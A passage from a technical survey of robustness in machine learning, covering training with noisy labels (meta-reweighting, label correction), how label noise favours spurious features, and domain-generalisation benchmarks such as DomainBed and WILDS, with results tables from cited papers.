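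Large-scale pretraining makes it even harder to rule out that a model has seen a corruption before. Modern vision models learn from huge collections of web images, many of which are blurred or JPEG-compressed. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are therefore now familiar to such models, and that their high scores may reflect exposure during training. It proposes six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web, including mosaics, stickers and patterns of geometric shapes placed over the picture.

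These distortions were much harder for current models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini. But the best vision models matched or beat the best human observers on them, so exposure to common corruptions can't fully explain their robustness. If a camera only needs to work in ordinary fog, it also hardly matters whether its model resists fog in general or was just trained on many foggy images.

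Pretraining helped far less when the view was a spurious feature. Kim and colleagues used plain imitation to train a model that started from Qwen2.5-VL, a large pretrained model of images and text, and it still failed every time they swapped the views. A pretrained model may recognise the objects well from either side, but later training can still link the view to the wrong task.

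## Experiments with wrong labels

Large networks can fit almost any set of labels, so with enough training they memorise the wrong labels along with the correct ones, even when the images are clear. Researchers usually study this with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They change a chosen share of the 50,000 training labels, then test the model on images whose labels they have not changed.

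### Weights from a trusted subset

In 2018, Mengye Ren and colleagues published one of the first versions of meta-reweighting, which learns example weights from a clean subset. In 2019, Jun Shu and colleagues replaced the separate weights with Meta-Weight-Net, a small network that computes an example's weight from its current loss. Meta-Weight-Net therefore uses the clean subset to learn one function instead of tens of thousands of separate weights.

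Meta-Weight-Net's gains over ordinary training looked large. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists results for CIFAR-10 with class-conditional noise, where all mislabelled images from a class get the same wrong label. With 20% of labels wrong, Meta-Weight-Net scored 90.3% and ordinary training 76.8%. With 40% wrong, the scores were 87.5% and 70.8%.

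Such scores can depend on when training stops. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and colleagues report that with 50% symmetric noise, Meta-Weight-Net scored 85.6% after its best pass through the data but 74.5% after its last. Ordinary training scored 78.2%. Finding the best stopping point also requires trusted labels to measure accuracy.

### Why the weights stop working

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a theorem about three phases of training. They analyse two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, with squared error. Let $u_i$ be the prediction minus the label for training image $i$, and $u_j^{\text{clean}}$ the same difference for clean image $j$. The similarity $K(x_i,x_j)$ measures how much a training step on one image moves the prediction for the other. In each round, the weight of image $i$ changes by approximately

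$$\Delta w_i \approx \alpha\eta\; u_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} K(x_i,x_j)\,u_j^{\text{clean}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are the step sizes for the weights and the model.

Training starts with an alignment phase. The network at first predicts zero for every image, so each $u$ is the label with its sign reversed. Suppose that $K$ is above $\gamma$ for two images of the same class and below $-\gamma$ for images of different classes. Every clean image then adds to the weight of a correctly labelled example, because the product of their labels has the same sign as $K$, positive if they share a class and negative if they don't. A wrong label reverses the sign of every term, so its weight falls. The weights start at ½, and by round $1 + 1/(\alpha\eta m\gamma)$ they reach 1 for all the correct labels and 0 for all the wrong ones. With $\alpha\eta = 0.001$, 100 clean images and $\gamma = 0.5$, that is round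 21.

In the filtering phase, the wrong labels keep a weight of zero while the network fits the correct ones. As the network's error on the clean subset falls, the signal eventually disappears, because $u_j^{\text{clean}}$ multiplies every term in the sum. In the earlier example with one parameter $\theta$ and a clean label of $+1$, the push that lowers the wrong example's weight is about 2% as strong at $\theta = 0.99$ as at $\theta = 0$.

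The approximation errors in the proof don't fade in the same way. They are of order $\eta + d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the width of the network, so a network 16 times as wide only halves the second term. Once the signal is smaller than these errors, the method can no longer tell correct labels from wrong ones, and wrong labels may regain some weight. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen slowly in an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits.

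It matters that the weights reach exactly zero, because a network that can fit every example will eventually fit those with small positive weights too. Runtian Zhai and colleagues showed in 2022 that many reweighting schemes may do no better than ERM in very large networks, assuming every weight settles at a positive value. Meta-reweighting avoids this result during the filtering phase.

The theorem covers very wide, fully connected networks, and its assumption about similarity is strong. A weaker version allows a constant offset in $K$, but images of the same class must still be more alike than images of different classes. Images of pet ferrets and black-footed ferrets may well violate this condition. The weight of a mislabelled pet ferret image could then increase because the image resembles the correctly labelled black-footed ferrets in the clean subset.

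The theory also suggests a cheaper method. If an example's weight depends on whether its label agrees with those of similar clean images, one can compare the images directly, without differentiating through a training step. Zhang and colleagues' feature-based reweighting (FBR) works in four steps:

1. Take each image's features from the network's second-to-last layer and subtract the average features of the clean subset.
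2. Measure the similarity between each training image and every clean image, and average it by class.
3. Subtract the second-highest class average, so that on average only the most similar class has a positive value.
4. Count similarity to clean images with the same label in the example's favour, and similarity to the others against it.

The table gives test accuracy with a clean subset of 2,000 images.

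| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Meta-Weight-Net, last pass | Meta-Weight-Net, best pass | FBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 87.0% | 85.8% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 78.2% | 74.5% | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-conditional | 85.0% | 77.8% | 88.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 58.7% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 42.5% | 46.5% | 58.2% | 65.4% |
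| CIFAR-100, 40% class-conditional | 42.7% | 45.3% | 53.4% | 73.2% |

FINE, which selects trustworthy examples without a clean subset, was the strongest competitor in most of these tests. FBR beat it by 11.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100 with class-conditional noise, but by about 1 to 3 points in four of the other settings, and FBR was 0.3 points behind on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. Some of FBR's advantage may come from its 2,000 trusted labels. On Clothing1M, a set of shopping-website pictures with real labelling errors, FBR scored 74.2%, compared with 73.3% for the best competitor and 68.9% for ordinary training.

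### How much depends on clean labels

Reweighting ignores a photograph if its label is wrong, whereas label correction tries to keep it because the photograph itself may be useful. In meta label correction (MLC), a second network rewrites the training labels, and a classifier trained on the rewritten labels is tested on the clean subset. MLC is slow because it has to differentiate through several steps of the classifier's training.

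Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, looked for a faster version of meta label correction. They used 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 49,000 with noisy labels. Their simplest shortcut overfitted the clean images and scored only about 68%, even when none of the labels were wrong. Their full method, EBOMLC, avoids this by computing the clean loss on a blend of 20% of the classifier's prediction and 80% of the label corrector's, so memorising the clean images reduces the loss less.

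Nguyen and Ta's comparison helps separate the value of clean labels from that of meta-learning. GLC, a method without meta-learning, uses the clean subset to estimate how often each true class receives each label, then accounts for labelling errors in training. DivideMix uses no clean subset, but uses losses to identify images that are probably mislabelled and treats them as unlabelled.

| Method | Clean subset | Meta-learning | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% class-conditional | Training time |
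|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | No | No | 85.2% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 1.12 |
| GLC | Yes | No | 86.2% | 64.4% | 89.8% | 0.33 |
| Ren and colleagues' reweighting | Yes | Yes | 78.0% | 55.8% | 80.9% | 1.69 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Yes | Yes | 71.6% | 48.4% | 84.8% | 1.89 |
| MLC | Yes | Yes | 86.1% | 74.1% | 87.1% | 2.28 |
| EBOMLC | Yes | Yes | 89.6% | 76.0% | 90.5% | 1.00 |

These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, with training time relative to EBOMLC. Across both datasets and all seven noise settings, GLC beat both reweighting methods in 13 of 14 comparisons, so a clean subset can be very useful without meta-learning. GLC does worse when the pattern of errors is hard to estimate. On CIFAR-100, 1,000 clean images provide only ten per class for estimating how often that class is mislabeled as each of the 99 others. With 80% symmetric noise on this dataset, GLC scored 23.3% and EBOMLC 35.4%.

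DivideMix's result of 77.7% shows that a clean subset isn't always necessary, even when most labels are wrong. But Sun and colleagues point out that methods like DivideMix still need clean data to choose their settings.

Sun and colleagues' own method, variational rectification inference (VRI), corrects the loss instead of the label. A second network takes an image's features and its label, and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each class. VRI multiplies the classifier's raw scores by these numbers before computing the loss, which makes a wrong label less misleading. The numbers are drawn at random from a distribution that a KL penalty keeps close to one predicted from the features alone. This limits the influence of a label that doesn't fit the image. With 40% instance-dependent noise, where ambiguous images are mislabeled more often, VRI reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared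 with 77.0% for ordinary training.

VRI normally uses 1,000 clean CIFAR images. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced them with the 1,000 training images that had the lowest losses. With 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 74.5%, because most of the selected images came from a few easy classes. Taking equal numbers from each class raised accuracy to 87.5%, compared with 53.1% for ordinary training. Balanced selection also helped on ANIMAL-10N, which contains photographs of easily confused animals, about 8% of which have wrong labels. VRI scored 85.8% with a balanced selection and 81.4% with an unbalanced one, while ordinary training scored 79.4%.

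However, a low loss shows only that a label is easy to learn. Pet ferrets always labeled "black-footed ferret" could pass this test. Trusted labels are also essential when most of a class's labels are wrong in the same way. VRI kept about 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 70% of each class was labeled as one other class. The noisy labels alone would indicate the wrong class in every case, so only the clean subset could correct them.

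### Errors that stay in the last layer

MAML does not use a clean subset of the data, but training on many small tasks may limit the damage from wrong labels. In few-shot classification, a model trained on many classes has to distinguish new ones, for example five classes with a single labelled example of each. Whole-class training is a simpler alternative to MAML that trains one ordinary classifier on all the training classes and reuses its features. Several earlier studies found that it works about as well as MAML.

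Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, argue that those comparisons were unfair, because choosing among all the classes takes more annotation than choosing among five. They measure the annotation budget $H$ by the information that the labels contain. For $m$ images in $C$ equally common classes, the expected number of correct labels is

$$m' = \frac{m}{C}\,e^{H/m}.$$

The labels are all correct at a budget of $m\ln C$ and random at a budget of zero. At equal budgets, MAML was more accurate than whole-class training on both Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and Mini-ImageNet.

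This measure strongly favours small tasks. It assigns the same value, $\ln 5$ per image, to perfect labels in five-class tasks and to only 5% correct labels in a 100-class problem. But a biologist who recognises a coyote at a glance does little extra work when the list of possible species gets longer. Guan and colleagues also prove a smaller upper bound on the generalisation error of meta-learning under certain conditions, but a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

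Their comparison at equal noise rates is easier to interpret.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Whole-class training | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 0% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Omniglot | 15% | 82.4% | 91.6% |
| Omniglot | 30% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0% | 47.0% | 46.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 15% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 30% | 29.7% | 37.5% |

To find out which layers the wrong labels affected, Guan and colleagues gave the networks the same batch of images after each pass through the training data and measured how much each layer's output had changed. With 15% of the labels wrong, every layer became less stable in whole-class training. In MAML, the shared layers stayed stable, and the instability was largely confined to the last layer, which has to adapt to each task. ANIL, a variant that adapts only the last layer, behaved the same way.

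This is unusually direct support for the hope that corruption will damage only a few parts of a model. A likely reason is that random errors differ from task to task, so they have little consistent effect on the layers that all tasks share. Errors that recur in many tasks might not cancel out. A layer can also remain stable even though it has learned something wrong.

### How label noise favours spurious features

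Wrong labels can also make a model rely more on the background. Qiao and Low (2024) prove this in *Understanding Domain Generalization* for ERM with a linear classifier that has far more features than training examples. A few invariant features can classify every example correctly if the labels are right. Some spurious features agree with the true label in a fraction $\gamma$ of the examples. Thousands of irrelevant features let the classifier memorise any example individually, and each memorised example adds $C$ on average to the sum of squared weights.

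Many classifiers fit such training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends to find one with small weights. Qiao and Low compare a classifier that uses the invariant features with one that uses the spurious features. Each must memorise the examples that its features misclassify.

With $n = 1000$ examples, $\gamma = 0.9$ and correct labels, the invariant classifier has nothing to memorise and the spurious classifier has to memorise 100 examples. If 25% of the labels flip at random, the invariant classifier has to memorise 250 examples and the spurious classifier 300. Those 300 are the 225 examples where the spurious feature matches the true label but the given label is wrong, and the 75 where the feature is misleading and the given label is right. The noise reduces the difference between the classifiers from 100 examples to 50.

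In general, if a share $\eta$ of the labels flips, the difference is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ examples. Qiao and Low's theorem states that the spurious classifier has the smaller weights, with high probability, if

$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \;\ge\; n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C.$$

The left side is the extra squared weight needed to use the invariant features instead of the spurious ones. Qiao and Low assume it is positive, because the shape of a cow is harder to learn than the colour of a pasture. In the example, 25% noise lowers the threshold from $100C$ to $50C$. If the invariant features need an extra $70C$, the condition holds with the noise but not with correct labels. Doubling the number of examples raises the threshold back to $100C$, so more data can compensate for the noise.

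The invariant features still predict the noisy labels better here, matching 75% of them, while the spurious features match 70%. In the original Colored MNIST, by contrast, colour predicts the noisy labels better than shape does. Qiao and Low's result shows that label noise can favour a spurious feature even when it is the worse predictor, because relying on it lets the model use smaller weights.

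In a simulation with 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.99$, ERM trained on correct labels was almost perfect, even on the minority of test cases where the spurious feature was misleading. As Qiao and Low added noise, errors rose much more for this minority than for the rest.

### Why some methods memorise less

On Colored MNIST with added label noise, IRM and V-REx did much better than ERM, and the gap grew with the noise. IRM's resistance is partly a side effect of its penalty. Consider one example with label 1, and let $\phi$ be the model's raw output, so that the predicted probability of the label is $\sigma(\phi) = 1/(1+e^{-\phi})$. If this example made up a whole environment, its IRMv1 penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ would be

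$$\big[\phi\,(1-\sigma(\phi))\big]^2.$$

The penalty is zero at $\phi = 0$, where the model's confidence is 50%. It peaks at about 78% confidence, then falls towards zero as confidence approaches 100%. With $\lambda = 100$, the peak adds 7.8 to the loss, while memorising the example can reduce the loss by at most 0.69. Gradient descent starting from 50% confidence therefore turns back almost immediately, even though complete memorisation would also avoid the penalty.

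This explanation is simplified. A real environment contains many examples, and IRMv1 squares their average gradient, so the effects of different examples can cancel. But the explanation fits Qiao and Low's experiment, in which neither IRM nor V-REx memorised many of the errors when trained with strong penalties for 20,000 steps on data with 25% label noise. V-REx's gradient has a similar property, since memorising unrelated errors in each environment tends to make the environments' losses differ during training.

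GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of the worst group,

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g R_g(\theta),$$

where a group might be a single environment or, say, all the cows in deserts. Concentrating on the worst group slows the memorisation of errors elsewhere, but nothing in the objective penalises it. After 5,000 steps, GroupDRO was only slightly behind IRM and V-REx. By 20,000 steps it had memorised the noise, as ERM had.

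The advantage disappeared on real photographs. Qiao and Low used Waterbirds, where the background correlates with bird type, and CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender. In one version of each dataset, every combination of label and spurious feature is its own environment. A more realistic version, marked with a plus, has two environments with slightly different mixtures of these combinations. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

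| Method | Wrong labels | Waterbirds | Waterbirds+ | CelebA | CelebA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None added | 86.7% | 81.5% | 88.1% | 71.7% |
| ERM | 10% | 61.4% | 64.6% | 63.1% | 65.4% |
| GroupDRO | 10% | 61.9% | 65.6% | 63.0% | 61.7% |
| IRM | 10% | 58.8% | 63.3% | 59.3% | 62.4% |
| V-REx | 10% | 59.2% | 66.6% | 60.2% | 69.9% |

Label noise was very harmful, as the theory suggests, but IRM did worse than ERM on all four datasets. V-REx did better on the two realistic versions and worse on the others. Qiao and Low also tested 10% and 25% noise on four datasets with unseen environments, including Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, did best, followed closely by ERM.

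Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they needed fewer training steps and had less time to memorise wrong labels. The spurious feature, a person's gender, may be harder to detect than hair colour. In the realistic versions, the strength of the spurious correlation differed by less than two percentage points between environments, compared with ten on Colored MNIST, which leaves little variation for the invariance penalties to use. The search for good settings was also limited, and GroupDRO scored well below its published results.

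### When a wrong label looks like a new environment

Methods for label noise have the opposite weakness. Many treat an example as suspicious if its loss is high or if it looks unlike the rest of its class. A correctly labelled coyote from an unusual camera may therefore seem as suspicious as a fox labelled "coyote". In *Noise-Aware Generalization*, Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) study the two problems together by training on several environments with wrong labels and testing on both familiar and new environments.

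This confusion occurred in VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. UNICON, a method that separates clean examples from likely errors, took most of its "clean" examples from one collection and marked most of another as noise. Adding UNICON to two domain-generalisation methods, SAGM and SWAD, lowered average accuracy from 89.5% to 85.3%. Making UNICON select equally from each collection raised accuracy to 88.1%, still below the score without UNICON.

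Discarding doubtful examples also loses useful information. Wang and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on only some of the training examples, on rotated handwritten digits. More than 20% of the examples that determined the boundary were in the region where mislabeled examples and examples from unfamiliar environments look alike.

Wang and colleagues' own method, DL4ND, uses environment labels to tell the two apart:

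1. Train briefly on all the data, since networks usually learn the general pattern before they memorise errors.
2. Divide the examples into low-loss and high-loss groups, and trust the labels in the low-loss group.
3. Average the features of the trusted examples for each class in each environment.
4. Give each high-loss example the class of the nearest average from a different environment, then continue training.

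If $\bar g_{c,e}$ is the average for class $c$ in environment $e$, an example $x$ from environment $e_0$ gets the label

$$\hat y = \arg\min_{c}\ \min_{e\ne e_0}\ d\big(f(x),\,\bar g_{c,e}\big),$$

where $f(x)$ are its features and $d$ is the cosine distance. Within one camera, a fox with the label "coyote" may resemble the coyotes because the same rocks are behind them. At other cameras the rocks are different, so a match has to depend more on the animal.

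The simplest test used RotatedMNIST, with handwritten digits at four angles as the environments. Wang and colleagues swapped 30% of the labels within four pairs of easily confused digits, such as 1 and 7. A baseline that compared examples within each environment, using averages of all the examples, left 75.7% of labels correct. Two of the ten digits belong to no pair, so if the 30% applies to the other eight, about 76% of labels were correct at the start and the baseline barely changed that share. DL4ND raised it to 98.1%, and accuracy at unseen angles rose from 87.9% to 97.8%.

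Gains on photographs were smaller and less consistent. On VLCS, which has real labelling errors, SAGM combined with SWAD averaged 90.3% accuracy with DL4ND and 89.5% without it. The largest gain was on Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects, where DL4ND raised one base method's accuracy in unseen environments from 40.3% to 52.6% under 60% symmetric noise. In tests with class-conditional noise on three datasets, adding DL4ND to SAGM or to ERM++, an improved form of ERM, raised accuracy in 15 of 20 comparisons.

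The camera-trap photographs illustrate both outcomes. The table gives accuracy at cameras not used in training.

| Base method | Wrong labels | Without DL4ND | With DL4ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGM | 20% | 40.4% | 43.5% |
| SAGM | 40% | 30.9% | 32.8% |
| ERM++ | 20% | 45.0% | 43.2% |
| ERM++ | 40% | 30.6% | 37.5% |

With 40% noise, relabelling by comparing across cameras got 74.3% of the changed labels right, against 64.3% when comparing within each camera. Even with the cross-camera comparison, about a quarter of the new labels were wrong, which may explain why relabelling can do harm when fewer labels are wrong to begin with.

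Comparing across environments wasn't always better. On microscope images of cells, DL4ND with SAGM and SWAD scored 47.3% in unseen environments, while a version that compared only within environments scored 49.0%. The within-environment version did much worse in familiar environments (68.5% against 76.6%), so the better choice depends on where the model will be used. DL4ND also needs the mistakes to differ between environments, because comparing environments can't reveal an error they all share.

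## Benchmarks of natural distribution shift

Natural shifts often change several things at once. A new wildlife camera, for example, changes the scenery, the light and the mix of species, and nobody knows in advance which features will keep working, whereas in Colored MNIST researchers chose the feature that would fail. Domain-generalisation benchmarks test methods on such natural shifts. Researchers collect data from several environments, train on all but one, and measure accuracy on the one left out. They repeat this for each environment and average the results.

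### Choosing settings without seeing the test

Every method has hyperparameters, settings that someone must choose before training, such as the weight $\lambda$ on IRM's penalty. Researchers normally try several values and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on held-back examples from the distribution they care about. In domain generalisation they have no such examples, because the test environment is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of choosing:

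- Training validation holds back a fifth of each training environment and keeps the settings with the best accuracy on those examples.
- Leave-one-out validation trains without one of the training environments, measures accuracy there, and keeps the settings with the best average over all such tests.
- Oracle selection uses held-back examples from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, but it can reveal whether any of the settings they tried would have worked.

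The choice among these rules can decide the result. In their version of Colored MNIST, each of the three environments serves in turn as the test environment. When the test environment is the one where the link between colour and label is reversed, a model that follows colour is right on 85% of the held-back training examples, while one that follows shape is right on at most 75%. Training validation therefore selects the colour model, which then scores 10% in the test. Leave-one-out validation also selects it, because colour predicts the label well in both training environments, and only oracle selection rejects it.

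When either of the other environments is the test, the reversed one is part of the training data. Colour then agrees with the label only about half the time overall, so ERM has to use shape. A model that follows colour in one of the three tests and shape in the other two would average

$$\frac{10+75+75}{3} \approx 53\%,$$

and ERM scored 52.0% with training validation. IRM scored 51.8%. With oracle selection, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM only to 58.5%. So good settings for IRM did exist, but finding them took labelled examples from the test environment.

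### ERM in a fair comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a benchmark that runs nine methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. On the five datasets of real images and drawings, every method used ResNet-50 and the same augmentation, which included random crops, flips and colour changes.

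The datasets include PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita, which contains camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues. One of the methods, CORAL, makes the averages and covariances of the features similar across environments.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average of seven datasets | Average with oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
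| ERM | 85.7% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 84.4% | 66.6% | 47.9% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| MLDG | 84.8% | 68.2% | 46.1% | 66.8% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | 86.0% | 68.6% | 46.4% | 67.2% | 69.1% |

Every column except the last uses training validation. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three selection rules. IRM's slight lead with oracle selection comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 69%, compared with 71% for ERM.

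On the camera-trap photographs, the selection rule affected accuracy more than the method did. Oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy by 5.5 points, while the best and worst of the nine methods differed by only 3.2 points under training validation.

ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by two points on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to the larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and say that rival methods might improve with the same changes. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) later reported lower scores on Office-Home but much the same ranking: 62.4% for CORAL, 60.9% for MLDG, 60.6% for ERM, 59.6% for ARM, 59.5% for V-REx and 58.0% for IRM.

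### WILDS and pretrained models

WILDS, which Koh and colleagues released in 2020, contains ten datasets with shifts that are more common in practice than a change from photographs to cartoons. Examples include satellite images from later years and tissue samples from other hospitals.

On Camelyon17, its tissue dataset, accuracy in familiar environments can be a poor guide to accuracy in new ones. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) lists ERM at 93.2% for hospitals included in training and 70.3% for a new one. CORAL scored higher than ERM at the familiar hospitals (95.4%) but much lower at the new one (59.5%). IRM scored 91.6% at the familiar hospitals and 64.2% at the new one.

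Both benchmarks are now history in one respect, since the strongest vision models start from far more pretraining than their original baselines did. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) describes a very simple way to use such a model. It averages the parameters before and after fine-tuning on the task:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

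Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.4 increased one model's score from 68.3% to 80.5% on ImageNet, and its average score on five shifted versions of ImageNet from 58.1% to 63.5%. The method also did better than standard fine-tuning on the satellite and camera-trap datasets from WILDS. It needs no environment labels and does not divide the task into parts.

Larger pretrained networks have also raised scores on Terra Incognita. Leading entries on HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* leaderboard score between about 61% and 70%, compared with 47.2% for ERM in DomainBed. The top entry uses CORAL, but also a different network and another method, so we can't tell from the leaderboard how much CORAL contributes.

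Pretraining makes it harder to say which environments are unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's protocol does not address the use of pretrained weights, and warns that information about the test data can leak into the comparison. As with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, a model may then score well in a new environment partly because it has already seen similar data.

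*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) presents a standardised benchmark for models that combine several kinds of input, covering nine methods and six datasets. It includes tests with corrupted and missing inputs, which earlier evaluations of these methods lacked.

### Which methods helped with which shift

DomainBed's average combines very different shifts. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, separated them, testing 19 methods on six datasets and training more than 85,000 models. They describe each image $x$ by attributes $y^1,\dots,y^K$, one of which is the label, and factor the distribution as

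$$p(y^{1:K},x) = p(y^{1:K})\;p(x\mid y^{1:K}).$$

They assume that a shift changes only the first factor, which says how often each combination of attributes occurs. The way a combination produces an image stays the same. They then create three shifts by choosing which training images to keep:

- In spurious correlation, an attribute is correlated with the label in most of the training data but not in the test.
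- In low-data drift, some values of an attribute are rare in training.
- In unseen data shift, some values are missing from training altogether.

| Shift | Most consistent improvement | Other methods that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Learned augmentation | Pretraining, standard augmentation |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining | Learned and standard augmentation, most domain-generalisation methods |
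| Unseen data shift | Pretraining, standard augmentation | Learned augmentation, DANN |

The learned augmentation used CycleGAN, a network meant to change one attribute of an image and preserve the rest. It could, for instance, turn a cow on grass into a cow on sand. Adding such images to the training data supplies the missing combinations. Like disentanglement, this separates the factors, but it does so in the training images instead of the model's representation, and it needs labels for the attribute. DANN trains features that prevent a second network from predicting which environment an image came from.

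Wiles and colleagues found limited improvement, if any, from disentanglement or from the domain-generalisation methods they tested, which included IRM. Their disentanglement method was a β-VAE, which receives no information about the factors, so its result doesn't count against methods that use pairs or interventions. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) reports a similar result. On a version of Camelyon17 with an artificial correlation between hospital and label, a β-VAE scored 88.5% and a plain VAE 88.6%, so pressure towards independent coordinates added nothing. Self-supervised features, which are also learned without labels, held up best under the most extreme shifts, so learning from unlabelled images seems useful here.

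The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Pretraining did best on the synthetic images, augmentation or DANN on the Camelyon17 tissue images, and a different network architecture on the camera-trap photographs. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but harmful on Camelyon17. The ranking of methods stayed fairly stable under label noise, but hand-designed augmentation became much less useful with smaller training sets.

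Wiles and colleagues present their results as evidence of progress over ERM, in contrast to DomainBed. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their largest gains came from pretraining and augmentation, and DomainBed's ERM baseline already used both on most datasets.

### Sparse features from many tasks

Fumero and colleagues gave disentanglement a better chance on real data. They start from the same assumption as Lachapelle and colleagues, that each task depends on only a few factors. Their training repeats four steps:

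1. Create several small tasks, each with a random selection of the classes.
2. Fit a separate linear classifier for each task on top of shared features.
3. Test each classifier on other examples from its task.
4. Change the shared features to reduce the test errors.

In the second step, a penalty shapes the classifiers' weights. Let $\phi_{t,c,m}$ be the weight that task $t$ gives feature $m$ for class $c$, and $r_m$ the share of all absolute weight that falls on feature $m$. For $T$ tasks with $C$ classes each, the penalty is essentially

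$$\frac{\alpha}{TC}\sum_{t,c,m}|\phi_{t,c,m}| \;-\; \beta\sum_m r_m\log r_m.$$

The first term makes each task use few features. The second is an entropy, which is small when tasks use the same features. Suppose the code contains two copies of brightness, and half of the tasks use each copy. The first term doesn't discourage this, since every task still uses one feature, but the entropy term does, because it would fall from $\log 2$ to zero if all tasks used the same copy.

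On dSprites images, where the factors are known, the DCI score for disentanglement was 27.8 without the penalty, 71.9 with only its first term and 98.8 with both terms. Setting $\beta$ too high merged features that should have stayed separate.

Nobody can compute a DCI score for real photographs, so there Fumero and colleagues measured accuracy under distribution shift.

| Dataset | ERM | Fumero and colleagues |
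|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 70.3% | 74.1% |
| Waterbirds | 81.3% | 90.5% |

The improvement on Waterbirds came mainly from birds on unusual backgrounds. Accuracy for land birds over water rose from 52% to 73%. The features also adapted better to new environments. With one labelled example per class, accuracy on VLCS was 68.2%, compared with 59.7% for ERM features. On PACS, the difference was only one percentage point.

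These are some of the best results for a disentanglement method on natural shifts, but they don't show that disentanglement caused them. Fumero and colleagues acknowledge that their theory's assumptions probably fail on real data. Training on many small tasks and refitting the last layer on balanced data might help for reasons other than disentanglement. The ERM averages for PACS, VLCS and Office-Home are also identical to those in DomainBed, so small differences in training could account for some of the gains there.

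### When sharing teaches the wrong clue

Learning several tasks together can also spread spurious features from one task to another. A model that has to name the animal in a photograph and classify the habitat needs background features for the habitat, and those features are then available for naming the animal. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proved for a simple case that if two tasks' labels are correlated, the best classifier for each task gives some weight to the other task's features.

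A numerical example shows why. Let each task have its own clue, right 80% of the time, and let the two labels agree 90% of the time in training. The second task's clue then matches the first task's label with probability

$$0.8\times0.9 + 0.2\times0.1 = 74\%.$$

A model whose own clue is imperfect gains by also using the borrowed clue. If the labels agree only 10% of the time in a new environment, the borrowed clue is right 26% of the time and makes the model's predictions worse.

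Hu and colleagues tested this with pairs of handwritten digits, where one task was to name the left digit and the other was to name the right. They changed the correlation between the two labels after training. The multi-task model was slightly more accurate than single-task models on the training data (98.7% compared with 98.1%) but less accurate after the change (84.6% compared with 87.4%). The wrong digit accounted for 33% of the total sensitivity of the multi-task model's predictions, compared with 26% for single-task models.

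Their remedy combines modules with invariance. It discourages correlation between the modules' outputs, lets each task use only a few modules, and penalises connections whose usefulness varies between distributions. It improved multi-task models by 5.5% on average across five benchmarks.

Meta-learning has a similar problem, according to Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning*. They took 300 training tasks and 100 test tasks from Mini-ImageNet, and halfway through MAML's training they measured how adapting to training task $i$ affected test task $j$:

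$$R_{i,j} = \frac{\text{loss on } j \text{ after adapting to } i \text{ and then } j}{\text{loss on } j \text{ after adapting to } j \text{ alone}}.$$

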